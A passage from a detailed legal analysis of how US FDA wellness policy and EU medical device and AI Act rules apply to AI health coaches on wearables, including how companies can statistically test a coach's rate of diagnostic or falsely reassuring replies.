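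These sellers knew what their customers wanted, though, and a company that trains its coach to refuse is in a much better position. Neither case involved software that writes its own text. The Supreme Court has also not settled whether evidence of intended use can go beyond a seller's claims. In a tobacco case in 2000, four dissenting justices agreed with the FDA that it can, and the majority declined to decide.

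The FDA's closest example from software is a locked function. A firm may sell software that includes a locked extra function, and the FDA may leave that function out of its review. The firm must obtain any necessary clearance before unlocking it. A general language model can always produce a diagnosis, so the company's instructions and filters serve as the lock. Unlike an ordinary software lock, however, instructions to a language model work most of the time but not always.

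The regulation protects the maker of an authorized or exempt device from being held to intend a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. This protection does not cover a wellness coach, because its users are consumers and the FDA has not authorized it. A company that finds diagnoses in its coach's logs has the kind of knowledge the regulation describes, which gives it a reason not to check them. However, the FDA says it would not treat a firm's safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use as evidence that the firm intends that use. Testing a coach to stop it from diagnosing seems similar, although the FDA has not said so.

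A company might also object that the First Amendment protects generated text as speech. The FDA answers that courts have long allowed the government to use speech as evidence of intent, in this field and many others.

Although a single medical statement probably isn't enough to make a coach a medical device, a pattern of them probably is, especially if the company knew about the pattern and did not change the coach.

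### The policy's wording is stricter

The general wellness policy depends less on intent. The FDA's conditions cover a sensor-based product's "functionality" and "outputs" as well as its claims, and a generated reply is an output on any ordinary reading. The FDA makes no exception for accidental outputs and sets no tolerated error rate, so taken literally, a product would fail the conditions if it produced one Message D in a million replies.

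I doubt the FDA meant that.

It wrote these lines without mentioning generated text. Honigman's account of an FDA town hall describes labelling and functionality that a company has "appropriately limited", which leaves room for a company that built sensible safeguards. Careful marketing is still not enough, because functionality can bring FDA oversight even for lower-risk wearables, as JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) advises companies to consider "realistic outputs" as well as their own claims when deciding whether a function is a device. That standard is sensible because it focuses on what the coach usually tells ordinary users rather than the strangest sentence a determined tester can extract.

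### The exemption for doctors' software

The 2016 law that excluded healthy-lifestyle software also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about diagnosis or treatment. This second exclusion covers only software that advises health care professionals, so it does not cover Message D, even though it allows software to discuss disease. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA considers whether the software supports the professional's judgment without replacing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

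A doctor who reads "these cuff readings fit stage 1 hypertension" can look up the guideline, repeat the measurement and examine the patient. Most users of a wellness app can do none of this. Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the more a program is a "black box" to professionals, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device. An AI coach may remain a black box to a user without medical training, even if it lists its reasons.

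Under the statute, this exclusion also does not cover software that analyses signals from a signal acquisition system. It therefore probably does not cover a coach that works from pulse waves, even if a doctor reads the result.

### Messages D and E under the test

Message D breaks several of the policy's conditions by telling the user that "your readings fit stage 1 hypertension" and suggesting medication, even though the user asked. A coach that usually answers this way is a medical device and needs FDA authorization. If the coach does so rarely and contrary to its design, the company has a defect to fix, and the FDA would have a weak case that the product is intended for diagnosis.

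A literal reading of the ban would cover even a refusal such as "I can't tell you whether you have high blood pressure," because it names the condition. The FDA would be unlikely to object, but a company that filters out disease names might block the best answer its product could give. A safer reply would be: "This watch can't answer that. A cuff reading can, and a health professional can explain the result."

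Message E tells a user with headaches, "Your readings are normal for you, so there is nothing to worry about." Nothing in the message is on the FDA's list of forbidden content. The FDA forbids a notice from calling an output abnormal but does not forbid calling it normal.

Message E still should not qualify. The FDA accepts these sensor outputs only if the maker intends them "solely for wellness uses", and using them to dismiss a symptom is a medical use, because ruling out a disease is part of diagnosis. The statutory exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software is also a poor fit, since it covers only functions unrelated to diagnosis.

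Because the user asked about headaches, the word "so" turns a comparison of readings into a conclusion about health. If the user had asked about the readings, a company could fairly argue that the policy allows comparisons with a baseline and that "nothing to worry about" is ordinary reassurance. "Your readings are normal for you" would be much easier to defend on its own, although a worried user might draw the same conclusion from it.

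A coach that regularly writes Message E therefore probably falls outside the policy. The FDA is unlikely to find out, because it does not plan to examine such products or expect their makers to report harm. Loeb & Loeb's *FDA Updates Its General Wellness Device Framework* (2026) lists which results sensor-based outputs may provide as one of the questions the policy leaves open.

### Warnings that cannot name the problem

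The ban on naming a condition also rules out some useful messages. Message C does not tell users which readings have changed, in which direction or why it matters. A clearer notice would read, "Your estimated blood pressure has been high for two weeks. This can be a sign of hypertension, so check it with a cuff." But a product that showed this notice would lose its wellness status.

Some of the vagueness in Message C is the maker's choice. The FDA bans naming diseases but not measurements, so the notice could say that the user's estimated blood pressure has been above their usual range. It could not give the reason to act, which is that a lasting rise may mean hypertension.

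The ban has a reasonable purpose, since people may take a named disease as a diagnosis. A company that wants to name hypertension can also seek clearance, as Apple did. But users may not understand the vaguer notice, and if the app has a coach, the obvious next step is to ask it, "What could this mean?" The coach then has to refuse, give an evasive answer or name some conditions. Message C complies with the policy by itself, but it is likely to lead to a conversation that is difficult to keep within the policy.

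### What the FDA has said about generative AI

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met to discuss generative AI in November 2024. In its summary for that meeting, the FDA acknowledged "open questions" about how to regulate generative AI products that may fall within its jurisdiction.

In November 2025 the committee discussed digital mental health devices. Mondaq reports that experts worried about missed symptoms and "scope creep", where a device is used beyond its intended use and the settings in which it was validated. The committee wanted controlled trials, clear procedures for escalating a case, and monitoring of changes to the model after release. According to RAPS, one speaker, Ray Dorsey of the Atria Health and Research Institute, thought clinicians should almost certainly oversee therapy chatbots before anyone considers letting people use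 them alone. The members were discussing therapy, not fitness, but scope creep also occurs when a sleep coach answers a question about headaches.

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, sets out a possible way to judge risk using two factors. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving information that directs nobody, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under supervision or alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the paper treats suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department as high risk, although both only give information.

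Several of the paper's points apply directly to wellness coaches. Hall Render notes that a reply can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even without words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less so. This weakens any claim that "Ask about medication" makes Message D less directive. A conversation can also begin with information and move gradually into instructions. Patients may be less able than professionals to judge an answer. The FDA is considering the harm from sending people to care unnecessarily and from failing to send them when they need it.

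Message E shows a difficulty with the activity axis, because it looks like plain information but will probably lead the user to do nothing. The FDA has at least noticed this danger, since one of the ten elements it proposes to test is whether a system resists giving too much reassurance.

All this applies only to medical devices, and the FDA did not say which generative functions are devices. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), from the law firm Covington, calls that question a threshold issue of critical importance to many developers. The FDA acknowledged only that companies are using generative AI in health care for purposes that may lie outside its device oversight. A company that considers its coach a wellness feature can therefore conclude that nothing in the FDA's paper applies to it.

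The paper is not even draft guidance. The FDA states that it changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority for these ideas. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away, noting that the key guidance took years to arrive after a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech* that in early November 2026 the FDA still only planned to develop a policy. However, the device centre has listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing this fiscal year.

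There are few precedents. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as proof that a product with a narrow language-model function can be cleared. The spokesperson and Innolitics may differ only on what counts as generative AI, because Innolitics itself describes UpDoc as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol.

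In 2024 Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that makes personal wellness recommendations, and it said the feature needed no submission to the FDA. AI-generated text can therefore reach users without FDA review even when a regulated sensor supplies the data.

The FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use without first obtaining authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The FDA may learn a good deal from TEMPO about how generated advice works in practice. But a company that calls its coach a wellness feature already sells it without authorization, so it has little reason to join.

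### Responses to the discussion paper

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, including some from patients, health care providers and device companies. The comments give conflicting advice.

Business groups want the FDA to settle what counts as a device before it grades risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the use of generative AI should not by itself determine whether software is a device. The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier simply because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends changing medication immediately. That distinction is sound, but it gives little reason to treat Message E as low-risk, because a user who accepts the reassurance may never make an appointment.

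The Chamber is more persuasive on the line between directive and non-directive output. It agrees that a disclaimer does not make an instruction less directive, and it asks the FDA for positive criteria with worked examples. Without such criteria, two companies could classify the same sentence differently.

People outside the industry have pressed for wider coverage. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. That would cover the gap that Dexcom and the wellness coaches occupy, but also a vast number of conversations unrelated to medicine.

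A separate dispute concerns timing. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to AI companies, strongly favours this trade because a study before release tests only one version of a model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. More fundamentally, she notes that the paper does not explain how a company should set the requirements that would determine its pass mark.

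### Testing a coach before release

A company can measure how often its AI coach breaks a rule without waiting for the FDA. It cannot check everything, and Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as conceding that it may be "unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input". But the company can check a sample of the coach's responses and calculate how often the rest might break the rule.

To estimate a failure rate, testers first need a random sample of users' real prompts, including misspelt and half-finished questions, together with the sensor data the coach would see. Before launch, a preview group is the best source. Testers should also build a separate set of difficult cases, such as users who keep insisting on a diagnosis, long chats that move from sleep to chest pain, and people whose blood pressure has been high for years. This set helps find faults, but testers should exclude its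 failure rate from the estimate for ordinary use.

The company should define a violation before anyone reads the replies. Two definitions would cover Messages D and E:

- The reply tells users that they have, may have or do not have a disease, or suggests a treatment.
- The user reports a symptom, and the reply relies on sensor readings to conclude that it needs no attention.

Clinicians from outside the company should grade the replies. According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper would allow a language model to be the grader if it meets the same expectations of independence. People then need to check a sample of its grades. The test should also cover the finished product with all its filters, because the FDA proposes to evaluate "the final user-facing device" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*) and not the underlying model alone.

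Suppose the graders find no violations in 3,000 independent, representative replies. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the violation rate. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no violations would be below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of replies gives approximately the same bound.

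The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a popular coach might write a million replies a day, and 0.1% of that is 1,000 replies.

| Replies tested, with no violations | 95% upper bound | Violations a day still possible at a million replies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | about 0.001% | 10 |

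A single violation in 3,000 replies would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The FDA's policy sets no acceptable rate, so no result of this kind proves compliance. The company can still use the result as evidence that it designed the coach to stay within a wellness purpose.

A low overall violation rate can also hide a high rate among questions about symptoms. If only 1% of questions concern symptoms, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Finding no violations in those 30 replies gives an upper bound of about 9.5%, so nearly one in ten people who ask about a symptom could still receive false reassurance. The company needs a separate sample of symptom questions. If it tested 3,000 of those and found no violations, the bound for this group would fall to 0.1%.

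Asking the same question many times is useful because a coach may refuse nine times and offer a diagnosis on the tenth. But replies to the same question are not independent. If the coach treats a given question the same way every time, ten replies to each of 300 questions count as only 300 independent replies, not 3,000, and the bound rises to about 1%.

If graders catch only 80% of violations, a clean result on 3,000 replies supports an upper bound of about 0.125% on the violation rate. Retesting until a version passes is a worse problem. A coach with a true violation rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-reply test, so a team that tries twenty such versions should expect one to pass by luck. Using fresh questions for the final test prevents the team from tuning the coach to the old ones, but a version can still pass by luck, so the company should count and report every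 attempt.

The bound applies only to the version the company tested and the kinds of questions it sampled. A new model, a rewritten instruction or access to medical records can change the replies, and the company then needs a new test. Many coaches run on another company's model, so the supplier may make the change. Innolitics recommends contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes, and it has proposed nightly tests to catch unannounced ones. Lenz points out that performance can also drift without any distinct update. Users may begin to ask different questions, for example after the company advertises the coach to people who worry about their blood pressure. A regular random sample of live replies would show whether the original estimate still holds.

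## Deciding whether a feature is a medical device in the European Union

In the United States, a wellness feature can meet the legal definition of a medical device and still reach the market, because the FDA has announced that it won't enforce the device rules against it. The European Union has no such general policy, so any feature that falls under the MDR must comply with it. A company that wrongly treats its feature as outside the MDR is selling a medical device illegally, even if no authority notices.

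### What counts as a medical purpose

Article 2(1) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, defines a medical device as any instrument, appliance, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose. These purposes include the "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease" and the investigation of a "physiological or pathological process or state".

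"Prediction" and "prognosis" were not in the directive that the MDR replaced. These terms matter for wearables because makers often advertise early warning of disease. An app that estimates a user's chance of developing hypertension is predicting a disease, even if it never tells users that they have it.

Article 2(12) defines the intended purpose as the use for which a device is intended "according to the data supplied by the manufacturer". Those data can come from the label, the instructions, promotional or sales materials or statements, and the manufacturer's clinical evaluation. This list is narrower than the American one, which also includes a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, but it still covers all advertising. Google's warnings about unnoticed high blood pressure and its footnote denying a screening purpose are both data from the manufacturer, and Article 2(12) doesn't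 rank one above the other.

Recital 19 of the MDR adds that software intended for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device. Wellness companies rely on this line, but it is weaker than the exclusion the US Congress passed in 2016. A recital explains a law and has no binding force of its own, so it cannot exclude a product that Article 2(1) covers. Recital 19 also does not define well-being.

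In *Brain Products* (C-219/11), decided in 2012 under the old directive, the Court of Justice of the EU held that equipment for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Without that limit, the reference to physiological processes could cover every heart rate monitor sold to joggers. The case concerned a system for recording brain activity that its maker did not intend for medical use. The Court gave sports goods that measure how certain organs are working as an example of products that are not medical devices. The ruling is still the best authority for a wellness wearable.

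A newer judgment makes the position less certain. On 2 July 2026, the Court decided *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a German case about identification wristbands for hospital patients (Cuatrecasas, *Is my product a medical device?*, 2026). According to the law firm Sidley, the Court held that the analysis includes both the manufacturer's intended purpose and whether the product objectively performs a function for one of the medical purposes in Article 2(1).

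The natural reading is that a product needs both, so a maker cannot turn an ordinary object into a medical device by calling it one. Wearables raise the opposite problem, because they may perform a medical function while their marketing denies it. Under *Brain Products*, a sincere denial should usually keep a product from being classed as a medical device, but an authority can doubt the maker's sincerity if the medical function is obvious. The FDA argued this more bluntly when it called blood pressure "inherently associated" with diagnosis.

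### Five steps for software

Most companies begin with MDCG 2019-11, guidance written by the Medical Device Coordination Group. The group consists of representatives of the member states and is chaired by the European Commission, to which people often attribute the guidance. The Commission announced the current revision, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), on 17 June 2025. The group states that its views are not legally binding, but in practice a company that ignores them will need a good explanation.

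The steps are as follows:

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, does it drive or influence one, or is it on the short list of products that the MDR covers without a medical purpose? If so, the MDR applies by that route.
3. Does it do more with the data than store, archive, transmit or simply search them?
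4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does the maker intend it for one of the medical purposes in the definition?

The third step excludes an app that only stores readings from a cuff, but not one that generates interpretations, because interpreting a reading is more than storing it. The fourth step excludes software that only produces statistics about populations. A coach that comments on one person's sleep clearly works for that person, and although a company might argue that its customers are not "patients", Article 2(1) refers to "human beings".

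For a wellness coach, the outcome therefore depends on the last step. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a consultancy's explainer, the answers depend almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does and very little on how it works. The 2025 revision of the guidance clarified intended purpose, modular software and risk classes.

### Snitem and the single function

The rule on modules comes from a case about hospital software. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia that helped doctors prescribe drugs. France required such programs to pass national certification. Philips and Snitem, the French trade body for medical technology, argued that the program was a medical device and already carried a CE mark, so France could not demand a second approval. The French Council of State referred the question to the Court of Justice, which answered it in *Judgment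 of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (C-329/16), usually called *Snitem*.

The Court applied two conditions, which Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, summarizes as the software's objective and the resulting action. To meet the first, the maker must specifically intend a medical purpose. The Court did not require a physical effect to meet the second. According to Portolano Cavallo's *EUCJ's ruling on the classification of software as medical devices* (2017), software that uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications or excessive doses is a medical device "in respect of that function", even if it never acts in or on the body.

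For wearables, a single sentence claiming a medical purpose can therefore be enough to bring a product under medical device law. A company can also divide its product, so that the sleep diary stays outside the MDR while the heart-rhythm alert in the same app carries a CE mark.

That division works well for templates but badly for an AI coach, which answers questions about bedtimes and hypertension in the same chat box, using the same model and data. Splitting the work among several pieces of software, as Google does, doesn't help if each piece may contribute to a medical answer. A company that wants the benefit of *Snitem* would have to separate medical functions from the rest, for example by sending every question about disease to a separate, certified function or to a fixed refusal, though the filter will sometimes miss such a question.

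### Rule 11 and the notified body

Software that is a medical device falls into class I, IIa, IIb or III under Annex VIII of the MDR, in rising order of risk. The maker of class I software certifies its own compliance. From class IIa upwards, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated to assess devices before sale. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), 51 notified bodies are designated under the MDR.

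Rule 11 of Annex VIII puts software in class IIa if it provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class IIa, or IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose variations could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is class I.

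Very little software falls into that last category. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, points out that almost any software for diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment also provides information that people use for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions. What makes software a medical device therefore usually puts it in class IIa as well. The institute quotes EK-Med, a German group of notified bodies, which warned that the rule would push software into higher classes, "especially for apps", and require more notified bodies and clinical trials. The law firm Gleiss Lutz now finds virtually no medical device software in class I, and Baker McKenzie (2025) says the rule affects most apps that help patients manage their own conditions.

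In February 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg in Germany also read the rule broadly. It held that a dermatology app belonged in at least class IIa, even though the app only collected photographs and questionnaire answers for a dermatologist to review. Class I is much harder to justify for an AI coach that interprets the data itself.

Requirements under European device law begin abruptly at the boundary of the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), whereas American requirements increase more gradually. The maker of a blood pressure feature just inside the MDR needs clinical evidence, a quality system, incident reporting and an outside assessor, while device law requires no evidence of accuracy for a feature just outside it. The device's class also affects whether the EU AI Act treats the software as high-risk. A company near the boundary has a strong incentive to describe its feature as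 wellness, and it writes most of the documents that determine whether the feature is a medical device.

National authorities don't always agree on what counts as a medical device. The Commission's evaluation of the MDR found that they and the notified bodies do not apply the requirements consistently enough, so two countries could reach different conclusions about the same wristband. Article 4 of the MDR lets the Commission decide for the whole EU whether a product is a device, after consulting the Coordination Group, but this process is slow for an app that changes every month.

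### The proposed revision

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and estimated that the whole package would save more than €3 billion a year. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11, among other provisions. According to RAPS, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to align software classes with clinical risk and avoid putting software in too high a class.

COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT, reproduces the draft rule. Software for diagnosis, monitoring and similar purposes would start in class I and move to a higher class depending on whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious, and whether the software "drives" or only "informs" clinical management. COCIR objects that no software would remain in class I, because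 the draft puts even software for non-serious situations in class IIa. The law firm Bristows reads the draft the same way and calls the classification changes "particularly underwhelming".

COCIR would replace the distinction between driving and informing with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output. The table compares the classes for software that a consumer uses alone. Its first column of classes is approximate because Rule 11 currently refers to the possible effects of a decision, not to the patient's situation.

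| Situation | Rule 11 today | Commission's draft | COCIR's main proposal, no professional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical: risk of death or irreversible harm | III | III, IIb or IIa | III |
| Serious: risk of serious deterioration | IIb | IIb or IIa | IIb |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | I |

COCIR's members make the software in question and would benefit from lower classes, but its criticism of the draft is sound. "Inform" and "drive" are hard to tell apart, and since the maker's stated purpose determines the class, a maker could choose whichever verb suits it. Oversight is easier to check. But COCIR's version would also let makers self-certify a consumer coach whenever the condition counts as non-serious. Much would depend on how that term is applied to conditions like hypertension, which is mild and symptomless on most days but can destroy a kidney over twenty years.

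Other parts of the proposal may matter as much for generated text. A maker and its notified body could agree in advance on a plan for future changes, which would suit a product whose language model changes often. The European Medicines Agency would help national authorities coordinate on borderline products. Makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that do not involve death, a serious deterioration of health or a threat to public health.

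None of this is law yet. The health ministers of the member states adopted their negotiating position on 8 December 2026, according to Pharma Deutschland's *MDR-Reform*, a press release from an industry association. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has approved a text that largely keeps the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the ministers must then agree on one text, and the present Rule 11 applies until they do.

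The TÜV association, which represents German testing organizations, criticized the ministers' position. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI. Its members earn money from the checks, so they are hardly neutral, but the point is fair for a coach that no doctor supervises. But a company that could certify its own coach as class I might stop insisting that the coach is only a wellness product. The coach would then have to meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, which COCIR notes apply to every class. Regulators would be able to oversee a product they currently cannot reach, though no one outside the company would assess it before release.

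### The five messages under the MDR

Message A, on sleep, is a wellness message under recital 19, and neither the app nor the watch is a medical device. The result is the same in the United States, except that the watch there relies on enforcement discretion. In both jurisdictions, advertising the feature for sleep apnoea would change the result.

The two systems differ most on Message B. Validating the blood pressure figure helps a maker qualify under the FDA's policy but does not affect whether the product is a medical device in Europe. Under the MDR, a blood pressure monitor is a medical device if it has a medical purpose but not if it is sold for a genuine wellness purpose, regardless of its accuracy.

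The maker of Message B can cite recital 19 and the sports goods in *Brain Products*, but it would have difficulty explaining what non-medical use the number has. A runner can use a heart rate to set a pace, but few people have any use for a blood pressure figure except to find out whether it is too high, and WHOOP has conceded that the research on other uses is thin. A national authority could reasonably conclude that the maker intends people to monitor themselves for hypertension. The feature is more likely than not a medical device, in class IIa at least, in which case the company would need a notified body's certificate before selling it. WHOOP has claimed a favourable reception in other markets, but a company shouldn't treat that as a ruling.

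Small changes to a product matter less in the European Union than in the United States. Drawing a line across the chart at 130 would break an express FDA condition, but in Europe it would be one more piece of evidence about the product's purpose. European lawyers have more freedom but less certainty because there is no list of forbidden words.

The FDA's permitted wording protects Message C, the two-week notice, in the United States, but the MDR has no similar provision. The company must therefore explain why it sends people to a clinic if it is not looking for disease. That explanation will probably fail for a function that tracks blood pressure or breathing and promises early warning, because the function monitors or predicts disease. A notice about falling step counts would be easier to defend. Vague wording doesn't help much in either case, and a company whose feature is already a certified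 device can tell the user what is wrong.

"Your readings fit stage 1 hypertension" is a diagnosis, so a coach designed to give answers like Message D is a medical device in class IIa or higher. If a coach occasionally gives a diagnosis it wasn't designed to give, the maker has a somewhat better defence than in the United States, because a sentence generated by the model is not obviously part of a label, an instruction or a sales statement under Article 2(12). But the company's invitation to use the coach is a sales statement, so a maker that invites questions about anything, as WHOOP does, will struggle to argue that the intended purpose excluded questions about blood pressure. If its logs also contain regular diagnoses, the coach has a medical function in fact, which is the second thing the Court looked for in *Diagramm Halbach*.

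Message E's lack of forbidden words matters less under the MDR, because telling someone with headaches that there is nothing to worry about provides information for a diagnostic decision whether or not it names a disease. A coach that regularly answers this way should be a medical device. Rule 11 might even put it in a higher class than a coach that gives Message D, because the class depends on the harm that a decision may cause. A wrong Message D sends the user to a doctor, who can correct it, while a wrong Message E leads the user to wait. If the headaches have a serious cause, the potential harm from waiting supports class IIb or III.

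## What EU law requires when the feature is not a medical device

The EU AI Act has strict requirements on accuracy, training data, risk management and human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk AI systems. A health product usually becomes high-risk because device law already requires an outside check. A wellness feature outside the MDR therefore tends to avoid the AI Act's high-risk requirements too. A few other duties in the AI Act still apply, as do several general laws on safety, liability and personal data.

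### How the MDR decides the AI Act question

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, and an AI system must meet both to be high-risk under it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain them as follows:

1. The AI system is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The MDR is one of these laws.
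2. The product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, normally by a notified body.

A blood pressure feature in class IIa of the MDR meets both conditions, because it is a medical device and needs assessment by a notified body. A class I device meets only the first. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* confirms that simple, self-certified class I devices are not high-risk. If the same blood pressure feature counts as a wellness feature, the MDR doesn't cover it, so it fails the first condition and the second doesn't apply.

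The coach might also meet the first condition through the watch. The watch contains a radio, so it falls under the Radio Equipment Directive, which is also in Annex I. The coach would meet the condition if it were a safety component of the watch. The Act's definition of a safety component includes one whose failure endangers people's health, and the European Commission counts false negatives as failures and chronic disease as harm. A coach that tells someone with dangerously high blood pressure that all is well arguably fits this definition.

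This route fails on the second condition because manufacturers can certify the safety of radio equipment themselves. The directive may require an outside check for other reasons, such as interference with other radio signals, but a paragraph the EU added to Article 6 in July 2026 excludes checks required only for such reasons.

The AI Act therefore adds requirements for features that a notified body already examines but not for those that nobody examines. Legislators chose this approach because they wanted to build on existing product law instead of classifying every product again.

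### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk requirements, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates that matter for wearables are now these:

| Date | What starts to apply |
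|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans in Article 5, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2026 | The transparency duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026; new bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emotion recognition |
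| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under Annex I, such as medical devices |

The omnibus moved only machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so medical devices remain in Section A. Products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as their own product law. For products in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU instead writes equivalent requirements into the product law.

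By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements it can limit for device makers because the product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission's separate proposal to revise the MDR would go further by moving medical devices to Section B, but it is not yet law.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The omnibus did not change the boundary between wellness features and medical devices.

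### Telling users that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to AI systems of any risk class, including a wellness coach. The provider must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system are told that it is one, no later than the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company can comply by saying so in one clear line at the top of the chat.

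The provider must also mark generated text in a form that software can read, so that others can detect where it came from. The marks help someone who finds the text elsewhere, but not the user reading it in the app. Google began releasing Health Coach in May 2026. If the coach was on the EU market before August, Google had until 2 December to add the marks. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the extra time applied only to marking and not to the duty to tell users about the AI.

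Neither duty concerns accuracy, and neither covers the point where AI may mislead a user most. A model may have inferred the "134/86" in Message B from a pulse wave, but if the sentence comes from a template, no language model generated the text and the user is arguably not interacting with an AI system. The company would then have to disclose the use of AI in the coach's replies but not in the blood pressure estimate.

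Who enforces these duties depends on who built the model. Since the omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems based on general-purpose models when the same company, or group of companies, develops both the model and the system. Google's coach, which runs on Gemini, seems to fit that description, but national authorities may be responsible for it because the rule has an exception for AI systems "related to products" under Annex I, and a smartwatch is such a product. National authorities are more clearly responsible for a coach like WHOOP's, which one company built with another's model.

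### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

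A harmful Message E meets much of this test, because it can persuade someone to stay away from a doctor and the harm can be severe. But it lacks the manipulative technique the test requires. Wrongly reassuring a user is a mistake rather than manipulation, even when the company should have caught it.

The case would be different if a company had tuned its coach to reassure people because worried users cancel their subscriptions. The company need not have wanted anyone to fall ill, because the ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective. Proving that the company tuned the coach for this reason would take internal documents or test results comparing versions of the coach. The ban is less likely to cover an inaccurate Message B, because an honest error in an estimate is not a technique for influencing anyone.

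### Is a stress score emotion recognition?

A wellness feature that is not a medical device can still be high-risk under the AI Act if it falls under one of the uses in Annex III. The most likely use is emotion recognition. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. Whether a stress score meets that definition depends on three parts of it.

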